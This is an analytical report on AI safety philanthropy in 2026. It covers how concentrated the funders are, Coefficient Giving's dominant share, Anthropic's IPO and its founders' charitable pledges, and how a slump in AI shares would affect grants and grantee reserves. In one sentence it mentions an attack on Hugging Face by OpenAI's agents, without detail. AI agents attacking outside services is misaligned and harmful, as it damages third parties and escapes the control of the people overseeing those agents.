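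*The Supply of and Demand for Charitable Donations to Higher Education* finds that gifts for long-term uses follow donors' incomes and house prices more closely than gifts for current spending do. An AI safety donor with heavy losses might similarly keep paying researchers' salaries but drop plans to endow a new institute.

Open Philanthropy increased its grants in 2022, when its assets almost halved, which is consistent with giving falling less than wealth. A proper test would compare each funder's assets with its new commitments over at least three years, because payments on old grants can hide a cut. It would also have to include funders that closed, since leaving out the FTX Future Fund would make donors in 2022 look much steadier than they were.

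Even a good result from that test might not hold in the next slump. When share prices fall, an ordinary charity's donors lose different amounts, and some lose nothing. Much of the money for AI safety comes from technology fortunes, some of them in AI companies, so its main donors could lose heavily while those companies were cutting staff.

A fall in AI shares could also change how donors see AI safety. Some might decide that dangerous AI is further away and give to global health instead. Others might decide that safety researchers now have more time, and give more. National figures on giving are little help in predicting which reaction would be more common, because few charities work on the risks of the industry that made their donors rich.

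## How narrow is the funder base in 2026?

Philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2026 is about as concentrated as if it came from three equal funders, compared with fewer than two in 2025. Most of the improvement comes from new or fast-growing funders, and much of their money was still only planned as of November 2026. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than the other twelve main funders combined, and almost all of its AI money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

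### Thirteen funders, but only three in effect

Manifund last updated its funder bulletin on 1 November 2026. The table gives its estimates in millions of dollars. A dash means that Manifund has no estimate.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 54.0% | 0.2916 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 13.5% | 0.0182 |
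| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 10.8% | 0.0117 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 5.4% | 0.0029 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | 5.4% | 0.0029 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 3.5% | 0.0012 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2.4% | 0.0006 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 2.2% | 0.0005 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 1.1% | 0.0001 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 0.6% | Under 0.0001 |
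| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | 10 | 0.5% | Under 0.0001 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 0.4% | Under 0.0001 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | 0.2% | Under 0.0001 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | 100% | 0.330 |

The sum of the squared shares measures funder concentration. Squaring gives large funders more weight, so the sum is 1 if a single funder pays for everything and close to 0 if thousands pay equally. One divided by the sum is the effective number of funders, meaning the number of equal-sized funders that would be equally concentrated. For 2026 it is:

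1 ÷ 0.330 = 3.0

In 2025 Coefficient had 72% of the total, and the squared shares added up to 0.541:

1 ÷ 0.541 = 1.8

Small funders hardly affect these results. With Coefficient at 54%, the effective number of funders could not exceed 3.4 even if thousands of small donors shared the other 46%. It could rise much above that only if the field gained a few more very large funders or Coefficient's share fell.

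Many of Manifund's inputs are best guesses. It took Longview's $200 million from hiring material that Longview has since removed, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund's $40 million from private messages, although the estimate in Manifund's own grants database is $25 million. It counts some money twice, such as when Coefficient gives to BlueDot and BlueDot passes the money on. It also leaves out smaller funders such as the Future of Life Institute, which listed $7.08 million in grants for 2025. Some grants never appear in public databases, and others move between years. Coefficient's 2025 total for one of its two funds fell by $12 million in two weeks as it redated or reclassified grants.

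The two Coefficient figures also cover different sets of grants. The $409 million for 2025 probably includes some grants for other catastrophic risks. Manifund describes the $1 billion for 2026 in the same way, but Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than that to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding alone. Coefficient counts biosecurity separately, at over $150 million by September. Using the $351 million that Coefficient reports for the same AI work in 2025, instead of the $409 million, raises that year's effective number to 2.0.

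### Whose money is it?

Some of these funds share a donor. Tallinn was the only donor in the 2025 round described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In the fund's 2026 main round, Moskovitz supplied $29.03 million of the recommended $63.13 million and Tallinn supplied the other $34.10 million. Both also give through Lightcone Commons. In the platform's launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected about $5 million from Moskovitz for the first round and $10 million from Tallinn, who would give it only if others gave as much.

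Adding these sums to Coefficient's $1 billion brings Moskovitz and Tuna to about $1,034 million, or 56% of the total. Tallinn's two contributions come to $44 million. The effective number of funders falls from 3.0 to 2.9. These figures treat all of Coefficient's $1 billion as the couple's money. This is reasonable because Muehlhauser (2026), who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, expected about that much for AI from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and further money from donors Coefficient advises (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*).

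The Lightcone Commons amounts are less certain. The donors that Habryka listed in July offered about $24 million in total. The platform's estimate for the round is now $45 million, and it no longer publishes most donors' amounts. Even if Moskovitz gave all of the extra $21 million, the couple's share would rise by only about one percentage point.

Regrouping therefore changes the overall measure very little, but it matters to someone looking for a second funder. A group that loses a Coefficient grant and applies to the Survival and Flourishing Fund is applying for money that is 46% Moskovitz's. BlueDot has raised $71 million, at least $25.6 million of it from Coefficient.

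The pooled funds are harder to trace because Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund don't publish what each donor gives. Either could contain more money from the same donors or money from a wide range of new ones. Astralis says that no single donor dominates its pool. Separate donors may also have similar investments. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI.

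### New funders, and how much they have paid

Excluding Coefficient, the funders in the table gave about $157 million in 2025 and expect to give $852 million in 2026. Almost half of the $852 million comes from five funders that had either no 2025 total or a total of zero.

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest of these. Manifund based its estimate of $250 million on two statements from June 2026, that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience" and that it planned to invest over $1 billion across several programmes in the following year. Resilience includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models, so some of this is not AI safety work in the usual sense. By 1 November the foundation had named three people working on resilience, but it had not published a list of the grants or offered a way to apply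 for AI safety money.

Astralis's $100 million was a target for the end of the year. By August it had "mobilised" more than $60 million, which could mean raised, promised or paid. It had raised and distributed over $30 million in its first 18 months, but the figure for 2025 is missing, and that gap accounts for part of the apparent growth.

The GTR fund has €50 million to spend over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. The foundation behind it was already supporting groups such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, but it has not published its past totals.

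Lightcone Commons is a new way of giving, but it does not add a new fortune to the funder base. It had not published a list of grantees by 1 November, though the forecasting site Manifold Markets had announced a $275,000 award from it.

A more cautious estimate for 2026 would use $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation and $60 million for Astralis. It would also replace Longview's and Macroscopic's targets with the most recent figures for money they moved, $75 million and $30 million. The total would then be $1,497 million, Coefficient's share would be 67%, and the effective number of funders would be 2.2, not much higher than in 2025.

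This calculation is somewhat unfair to the smaller funders, because Coefficient's $1 billion is also a forecast, and it counts commitments rather than payments. But Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone, more than the OpenAI Foundation's estimate for the whole year, so it looks fairly likely to meet its forecast.

Anthropic's founders and staff are the largest potential new funders. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated early in 2026 that the founders' pledges could be worth nearly ten times everything Coefficient had ever given. Anthropic has since listed its shares, but many employees cannot sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

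### Which recipients are most exposed

Large research organisations are the most likely to depend on Coefficient, because few other funders can make grants of the size they need. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's average grant in 2026 was about $550,000, so matching that amount would take roughly 290 such grants. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, was running on a $36 million grant. Its independence from OpenAI therefore depends a good deal on one philanthropic funder. Kairos, which helps new people enter the field, raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years and planned to double its staff within six months. An organisation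 that hires this quickly has a much larger payroll to cover if the grant is not renewed.

Not all the grantees that want to get only a minority of their money from Good Ventures can do so. If every grantee matched each dollar from Coefficient with a dollar from another funder in the table, Coefficient could place at most $852 million of its $1 billion. On the cautious figures, the limit would be $497 million. The real limit would be lower because other funders also support groups that get nothing from Coefficient. Government grants and earned income can help, but many organisations must be getting most of their philanthropic money from a single source. Muehlhauser confirms that other donors' money is scarcer than Coefficient's.

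Individuals and new projects can apply to a more balanced set of funders, but these funders give far less money. Six of the thirteen funders accept general applications: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, the GTR fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give about $140 million, or 8% of the total. Tallinn is the largest donor, providing about 31% of that $140 million, followed by Moskovitz with 24%. Grouped by donor where the split is known, the six have an effective number of about 4.6.

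Competition for this money can be severe. Grantmaking.ai, a new programme run by Manifund with $1 million from one donor, funded 33 of 581 applications, or about 6%. A favourable review doesn't guarantee a grant. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process admitted in September that it had not forwarded some of its evaluators' grant recommendations.

Policy groups have to consider who a donor is as well as how much they offer. Coefficient Giving argues that right-of-centre groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and European groups from European ones. Astralis and the GTR fund may therefore be more valuable to a European group than you would expect from their budgets. A group that criticises AI companies may not want money from the OpenAI Foundation. Without that foundation, Coefficient's share rises to 62% and the effective number of funders falls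 to 2.4.

Some groups can't get money from Good Ventures at all. Leaving Coefficient out of the table raises the effective number of funders to 5.5, but these groups are no better off, because they have lost access to more than half of the money and about three-quarters of the rest comes from four funders that don't take general applications. The smaller funders have preferences too. In *Podcast: Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka said he thought the Survival and Flourishing Fund had been risk-averse and opinionated about what it allowed.

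The founders of Good Ventures may still work with an organisation that it has excluded from funding. Good Ventures made Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, ineligible for grants, yet Moskovitz gives through the platform that Lightcone launched in 2026. He may be more comfortable using Lightcone's software and evaluators than answering for Lightcone as a grantee. Donors can leave the platform between rounds, though, so he could stop giving this way.

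### What companies spend

Comparing philanthropy with AI companies' own safety teams is difficult. McAleese's older estimate for four companies was about $32 million a year, but salaries and the companies have grown enormously since. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that people working on safety at big AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year. A company that employed 100 of them at $2 million each would spend $200 million a year, as much as Longview hoped to move in 2026, before paying for computing power. On these purely illustrative figures, internal spending by a few companies could be comparable with the whole philanthropic total.

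Companies' funds for outside researchers are much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum's 11 grants totaled just over $5 million, and Mercor, which runs a platform for hiring experts, committed $5 million to safety research in September 2026. Each sum is about 0.3% of what the philanthropic funders expect to give that year. An independent group could not expect these funds to replace a lost Coefficient grant.

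### The case for a dominant funder

Coefficient has made AI grants since 2015, and Muehlhauser claims that its staff have more experience of AI safety grantmaking than anyone else. They also see private information about the results of earlier grants, which a new donor would take years to collect. Dividing Coefficient's budget among ten new foundations would not by itself give them experienced staff. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 full-time staff working on AI safety, out of 140 at all thirteen funders, or 54%, the same as its share of the money.

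Trust also takes time to build. According to Habryka, GiveWell, from which Coefficient grew, was so open about its reasoning that Moskovitz was willing to let it distribute much larger sums. Most rich donors have no comparable relationship with anyone who understands AI safety.

A large funder can also act quickly. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Its typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its main round in April and announced the results at the end of September. It makes smaller grants faster.

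A donor with enough capital can also provide steadier funding, by promising several years' support and keeping the promise through a bad year, as Open Philanthropy largely did in 2022. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025, with about $10 billion more in Good Ventures. At those values, $1 billion a year for AI safety would be just under 5% of the total, before counting the couple's other causes.

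### The case against

The same arrangement creates a single point of failure. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that Good Ventures has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient. A change of mind by the couple, a dispute with Coefficient or a serious problem inside Coefficient could therefore interrupt more than half of the field's philanthropic funding.

Coefficient's plans can change quickly even without a crisis. In March 2026 its chief executive warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating new organisations instead. By September Coefficient was on course to nearly triple its AI giving. The rest of the field could not make up for an equally large revision in the other direction.

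Coefficient is large but still short of staff time. Muehlhauser wrote that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually means that millions of dollars sit in an account for another year. This puzzled a commenter named Scott, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He could immediately name five organisations, including Apollo Research and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He asked why Coefficient couldn't find good grants if part-time evaluators could do so in a month or two.

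Muehlhauser replied that some groups want other donors, that some extra spending falls below Coefficient's standard, and that his colleagues can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months. He also thought evaluators with more time and context might have rejected some of the fund's choices. His answer is reasonable for any one grant, but it also means a good organisation may have to wait because the largest funder is busy. This would be less likely if there were several funders of similar size.

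Mistakes are also harder to correct when one funder is so large. Coefficient was slow to fund technical safety research, then raised its spending on it from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. It was glad that the much smaller Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been supporting such work. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought Good Ventures' 2017 grant to OpenAI, which Forbes India puts at $30 million, looked terrible in hindsight. Whether or not that is fair, researchers who think Coefficient is making a similar mistake may hesitate to say so if it pays their salaries.

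Coefficient accepts much of this criticism. In its 2025 appeal for more funders, it estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as what Good Ventures would fund with its next dollar. Coefficient was trying to attract donors, so the estimate warrants caution. But the reasoning is plausible, because other donors can support work that Good Ventures declines and give grantees income that is independent of Good Ventures.

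New donors add less independence if they all take the same advice. Coefficient was advising more than 20 individual AI safety donors in October 2025 and dozens by spring 2026. Their money protects grantees if Good Ventures withdraws, but not if Coefficient's staff make a mistake. Coefficient seems aware of this, since it welcomed the independent advice that Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund give donors.

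The smaller funders also share advisers. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and now do so for Lightcone Commons. Lowe Lundin, who runs the Transformative AI Fund, also evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund, is on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. These people often disagree with one another, and experts without such ties would be hard to find in a field this small. But if two or three of them consider an applicant weak, the applicant could receive several rejections that look independent but rest on much the same opinions.

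## What would a fall in AI share prices do to safety funding?

A fall in AI share prices would reduce the money AI safety groups hope to receive before it affected most of their current grants. Anthropic's founders and staff have promised shares worth well over $100 billion to charity, but they can't transfer most of them until spring 2027 or later. Existing funders would probably cut their grants more slowly, though several could cut them at the same time if they own similar shares. A long slump might eventually slow AI development too, but Anthropic, at least, has enough cash to carry on for years.

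### Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the offering was 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 but closed at just over $97, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

Anthropic's shares closed at $81.91 on 24 November, below the offer price for the first time. A Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times linked the fall to a wider technology sell-off. Investors doubted that AI companies would earn enough to justify their spending, and higher interest rates were making data centres more expensive to finance. One analyst also thought Anthropic had raised too much money.

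The next day the price touched $73.85, 36% below its first-day high. It then recovered quickly, and CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported a new high of $122.18 on 3 December. The shares closed that day at $121.04, 46% above the offer price, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Just Got More Good News. Is the AI Stock a Buy?* (2026).

This slump was too short to test how funders behave, since few revise their budgets every week. But a foundation that valued its Anthropic shares at the 25 November low would have got a figure 39% lower than on 3 December.

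### Three billion shares promised to charity

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings from the prospectus, which total about 1.70 billion shares, so the pledge covers roughly 1.36 billion. Those pledged shares were worth about $113 billion at the offer price, close to the Associated Press's figure of $112 billion.

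Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund. It matches employees' gifts of shares three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. TechCrunch estimated employees' pledges at about $23 billion at a share price of around $95, which implies roughly 240 million shares.

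| Source of the gift | Shares | At $73.85 (low, 25 November) | At $83 (offer price) | At $121.04 (close, 3 December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | 1,361M | $101B | $113B | $165B |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847M | $63B | $70B | $102B |
| Company match | 550M | $41B | $46B | $67B |
| Employees' pledges | 242M | $18B | $20B | $29B |
| Total | 3,000M | $222B | $249B | $363B |

With three billion shares, each $1 rise in the share price adds $3 billion to the total. The rise between 25 November and 3 December added about $142 billion, more than 75 times what the thirteen main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. But these are paper values, and charities that all tried to sell within a few months would probably push the price down, because three billion shares is more than two and a half times the number Anthropic sold in its offering.

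The co-founders' pledge is the largest of the four and the least binding. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* that Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves their timing, amounts and recipients open. In October, Sataua (2026) valued the same pledge at the latest private share price in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Its value had more than doubled by early December.

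The co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, so a crash would shrink their gifts even if they all kept the pledge. They would have little financial reason to revoke it. If the shares fell 90% from the offer price, each would still have about $2 billion, including about $400 million outside the pledge. The greater risk seems to be that they change their minds about which causes deserve the money.

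The company's match is more secure because Anthropic has already reserved the shares. Weinberg pointed out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the match costs the other shareholders money, and they might resent it more after a fall in the share price. But the co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, so outside investors could not easily force Anthropic to end the match.

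If Anthropic's share price halved, the Public Benefit Fund's existing shares would be worth half as much and the fund would have little prospect of receiving more. The board can give the fund another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. TechCrunch puts the first threshold at $124.50, only 3% above the close on 3 December.

### How much would go to AI safety?

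Only part of this money would go to AI safety, and the Public Benefit Fund may provide very little. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests large donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers affected by AI. The company keeps its own safety research in the main business because it considers that research commercially useful as well as publicly beneficial. The fund's first announced commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers.

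Employees are more likely to support safety research. TechCrunch's interviews suggested much of their money would go to groups connected with effective altruism and AI safety. But effective altruists also support global health and animal welfare, and an Associated Press story on KSL describes charities in both fields preparing for donations. At least one co-founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children.

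At the 3 December share price, the employees' pledges and the match are worth about $96 billion. If a tenth of that went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive $960 million a year, about half of what the thirteen funders expect to give in 2026. If the share price halved and stayed there, the field would receive $480 million a year. The tenth and the ten years are guesses, but even a small share of these gifts could change the field's finances, and a crash could wipe out much of that money.

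Some charities are already preparing for more donations from AI wealth. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading US AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more future funding for such work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has been building up its supply of mobile phones for new recipients. An AI safety group that hires because it expects more donations could have to cut jobs after a crash, even if none of its existing donors had lost anything.

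### The lock-up

A lock-up is a period after a stock market listing when insiders may not sell their shares. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that they must arrange each sale at least 30 days ahead, and many employees must do so 60 days ahead. The Associated Press reported that for many employees the restrictions also cover gifts. The co-founders can't sell most of their shares for 365 days, until November 2027, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

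Until then, a donor who fears a crash has few ways to protect a promised gift. After the lock-up, an employee can give shares to a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable money until the donor recommends a recipient. If the fund sells the shares at once, a later crash won't reduce the gift. But the money may stay in the account for years before a researcher receives any of it.

The end of the lock-up could itself cause a fall. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists the releases in the prospectus, which include up to 1.6 billion shares in the first 76 days. Up to 3 billion more become available after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or in mid-May if that comes sooner. Not everyone who can sell will, and the price may already reflect some of the expected selling because investors know the dates in advance. Still, many employees may make their first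 large gifts while other insiders are selling.

### What the existing funders own

OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so a slump might not appear in the value of the OpenAI Foundation's large stake until the company next raised money or listed, which could happen in 2027. Even if the stake halved in value, the foundation could probably afford the roughly $250 million Manifund expects it to give in 2026. Raising cash could be a more immediate problem, because buyers for a large block of unlisted shares can be hard to find in a slump.

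Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. Their spokesperson told the New York Times that they had moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. It is unclear whether that nonprofit is linked to their foundation, Good Ventures, or how much of the couple's other wealth is in AI and technology. If the nonprofit funds AI safety work, a fall in Anthropic's share price could reduce grants without making the couple poorer.

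Suppose a foundation has $20 billion, close to the combined size of Moskovitz's fortune and Good Ventures in late 2025. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that 60% of it is in AI and technology shares. If those shares halve, the foundation loses 30% of its assets:

$20 billion × 60% × 50% = $6 billion

The effect on grants depends on how a foundation sets its budget. Grants fall at once if it pays out 5% of its current assets each year, and gradually if it pays out 5% of its average assets over three years. This example assumes that the shares don't recover, and leaves out other investment returns and the reduction in assets from the grants themselves.

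| Budget rule | Before the fall | First year after | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of current assets | $1,000M | $700M | $700M | $700M |
| 5% of the three-year average | $1,000M | $900M | $800M | $700M |

The averaging rule gives grantees $300 million more over the three years, which the foundation has to take from a smaller endowment. If the shares recover fully by the second year, both rules pay out $2.7 billion in total. The averaging rule pays $900 million each year, while the other rule cuts grants to $700 million in the first year and restores them to $1 billion in the second, when researchers dismissed after the cut might not come back.

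A sudden cut would hurt new applicants most. If a foundation has promised $600 million of its annual budget to long-term grantees, cutting that budget from $1 billion to $700 million reduces the money for new grants from $400 million to $100 million. A foundation can also ignore its spending rule. Open Philanthropy raised its grants in 2022 although its assets had almost halved.

### Why ten funders may be no safer than two

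Having more funders helps less if they own the same kinds of shares. Volatility is the usual size of the yearly swings in an investment's value, measured by their standard deviation. Correlation measures how closely two investments move together, from 0 if their movements are unrelated to 1 if they move in perfect step. If ten funders are the same size and each has a volatility of 40%, their combined wealth has a volatility of:

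40% × √(1/10 + 9/10 × correlation)

If ten funders are independent, their combined volatility is about 13%. If the correlation between them is 0.7, it is about 34%, not much better than relying on one funder. Two independent funders would be safer than these ten, with a combined volatility of 28%. Even a thousand funders with a correlation of 0.7 would have a combined volatility of about 33%.

The actual funders vary greatly in size, and in 2026 funding is about as concentrated as if it came from three equal funders. On the same assumptions, their combined volatility would be 23% if they were independent and 36% at a correlation of 0.7. Adding donors with AI fortunes would therefore do little to stabilize funding. A donor whose money came from food or railways would help more, even with a smaller fortune.

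Nobody has published enough about these donors' investments to calculate the real correlation. AI shares fell together in November. On the day after Anthropic's listing, The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* reported losses of about 6% at Nvidia and more than 8% at AMD, another chip maker. But they don't always move together. Anthropic fell again on Monday 23 November, when the Nasdaq had its best day since April 2025. The next day Anthropic lost 6.5% while the Dow Jones, which includes many older industrial companies, rose 0.9%.

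These calculations cover donors' wealth, which usually changes more than their grants do. They also leave out AI companies' own safety teams. Funding for Anthropic's safety research and the value of its shares both depend on its business, so a bad year could weaken both its internal research and its employees' donations.

A fall in share prices could make it easier for independent groups to hire experienced safety researchers, provided the groups still had the money for salaries. Safety researchers at large AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year, presumably much of it in shares, so their jobs would pay much less if those shares lost half their value.

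### Would a crash slow AI as well?

A long slump in AI share prices could plausibly make lost safety funding matter less, especially if AI companies struggled to borrow or sell new shares. If investors stop paying for larger models, dangerous systems may arrive later, giving safety researchers more time. By some estimates, AI spending was on course to pass $1 trillion in 2026, and companies could not easily maintain that without investors' support.

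But a fall in valuations is different from a fall in research spending. When Anthropic's shares trade at a lower price, the buyer and seller are affected, but the company keeps the money it has already raised. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. Anthropic's share of the offering added more than $90 billion before fees.

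Anthropic has also committed much of this money to cloud computing, for which it owes around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, so the cash would cover about three to five years of payments even if Anthropic had no revenue. thezvi puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which would use up the cash in two or three years if spread over the same period. Anthropic could probably keep paying for longer, since it had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

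These contracts could make a crash worse for safety teams. If Anthropic needed to save money quickly, it could stop hiring or close a research project, but it would still have to pay for most of the computing power. But if customers bought less than Anthropic expected, it could lend the spare computing power to safety researchers at little extra cost, if it made their work a priority.

Weaker companies would have to slow down sooner than stronger ones. Many AI and infrastructure companies have already delayed their listings to 2027, and those with less cash may have to cancel data centres. The best-funded developers could then face less competition, which might allow them to take more care with new models. But they might also hire the researchers and buy the chips that weaker rivals could no longer afford.

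The need for safety work after a crash also depends on what caused it. If share prices fell because new models had stopped improving, it would be reasonable to expect dangerous systems to arrive later. But the fears behind November's sell-off included higher interest rates, political opposition to data centres and turmoil in Nvidia's leadership, none of which is evidence about what the next model can do. Some investors also worried that cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would reduce Anthropic's profits. In that case, its shares could fall while powerful AI became more widely available, and the need for safety work would probably grow.

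Even if AI development slowed, the extra time would not make up for the lost money. Suppose a donor plans to spend $5 billion on AI safety over five years, or $1 billion a year. If AI development took twice as long, the donor could spread the same sum over ten years, at $500 million a year. But if the crash also halved the $5 billion, the donor could spend only $250 million a year. Slower AI development is a good reason to spread grants over more years, but the donor would still fund only half as much work in total.

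Timing weakens the argument further. In the example above, the foundation's grants fell in the first year after the crash, whichever rule it used, but a developer with as much cash as Anthropic might not have to cut its research for several years. For most of that time, there would be less money to study new AI systems, while the systems would keep improving at about the same rate.

### Depending on an AI company's goodwill

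A high share price would remove the market risk, but donors connected with an AI company might still disapprove of what a grantee says. Anthropic's leaders are far from the field's only funders today. Moskovitz and Tuna supply more than half of the philanthropic funding expected for 2026, and Anthropic's co-founders can't sell most of their shares before November 2027. By 2028, however, some groups could get most of their money from current or former Anthropic employees.

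If a policy group got half its income from Anthropic's employees and wanted a law to delay the release of powerful models, that law might reduce the value of the shares the group's donors planned to give. The donors might support the law anyway, since many joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI. But the group's managers would know that the law could reduce its income, and might soften a report before anyone complained.

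Gifts from employees are less of a problem than gifts from the company. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and they choose their own charities, so a group that offends some of them can still appeal to others. Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported in October that details of the fund's governance were still to come. Before relying on the fund, a critic of Anthropic would need to know who chooses its grantees.

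Coefficient Giving has tried to remove its financial interest in AI companies. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures would give any shares they receive from investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient has nothing to gain when it funds policy work that affects those companies. The foundation reports that Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. If the companies fail, the foundation will have less money for mosquito nets, but Coefficient's AI safety grants won't depend on the companies' share prices. The Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved to a nonprofit in 2025 seems to be a separate arrangement, and its effect on their independence is hard to judge while the nonprofit remains undisclosed.

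The Astralis Foundation goes further by refusing money from the major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy. Its grantees can criticise Anthropic without worrying that Astralis will lose a donor there, but Astralis has given up what may become the field's largest new source of money. The rule gives only partial protection from a crash, because Astralis's donors can still own AI shares. Many may soon own them without choosing to, since index-tracking funds could buy up to 30% of the shares in Anthropic's offering by the end of 2026.

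## How can safety organisations and funders reduce the damage?

A cash reserve is the most dependable protection a safety organisation can give itself, because it helps no matter why income fell. Having several funders helps when one of them leaves, but much less in a general slump. Funders can do more than grantees, mainly by paying promised money early and giving long notice before they stop funding. AI companies have made few commitments that outsiders could check about safety staff or computing power.

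### Reserves and staged hiring

A reserve gives a group time to find new money or to close in an orderly way, but it delays research that the money could have funded. Cash or short-term government bonds are safest, since shares could lose value in the same slump that reduces the group's income.

A group can build a reserve only if its funders allow it. According to Manifund, the Foresight Institute's latest call for AI projects typically offered $30,000 to $100,000 and capped overheads at 10%. That cap leaves little to save after rent and accounting. Coefficient Giving's $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact, by contrast, is for general support over three years, so BlueDot can presumably save some of it.

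Hiring can use up a reserve as quickly as losing a donor. Suppose a group has $8 million, no other income and 20 staff who cost $200,000 a year each. Its money will last two years. With 50 staff it would last less than ten months:

$8,000,000 ÷ (50 × $200,000) = 0.8 years

If the group first grew to 30 people, its money would last 16 months, and it could wait for another grant before hiring the rest. Staged hiring protects against every kind of shock, but some good candidates will take other jobs in the meantime. Fixed-term contracts also limit the group's risk, mostly by passing it to the staff.

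BlueDot's staff grew from 6 to 20 in the six months to October 2026, and it plans to have about 50 a year later. Coefficient gave it a three-year grant in 2025, which will probably end within about a year of BlueDot reaching that size. BlueDot has raised other money too and may have ample reserves, but it also gives money away. A group with less money would be taking a serious risk by growing this fast.

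Pledges are a poor basis for permanent jobs. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted in the Associated Press story on KSL, expects donors with AI fortunes to feel more urgency than earlier donors, but thinks few technology executives have given away most of their wealth.

### Does varied income make a nonprofit safer?

Advisers often tell nonprofits to diversify their income, but research only weakly supports this advice. *Meta-Analysis for Nonprofit Research* (Hung and Lu, 2023) lists two reviews that pooled earlier studies. Hung and Hager combined 296 results from 40 studies and found a small positive link between varied income and financial health. Lu, Lin and Wang combined 258 results from 23 studies and found no link between varied income and financial vulnerability, but a small negative link with financial capacity, roughly the resources a nonprofit has for its work.

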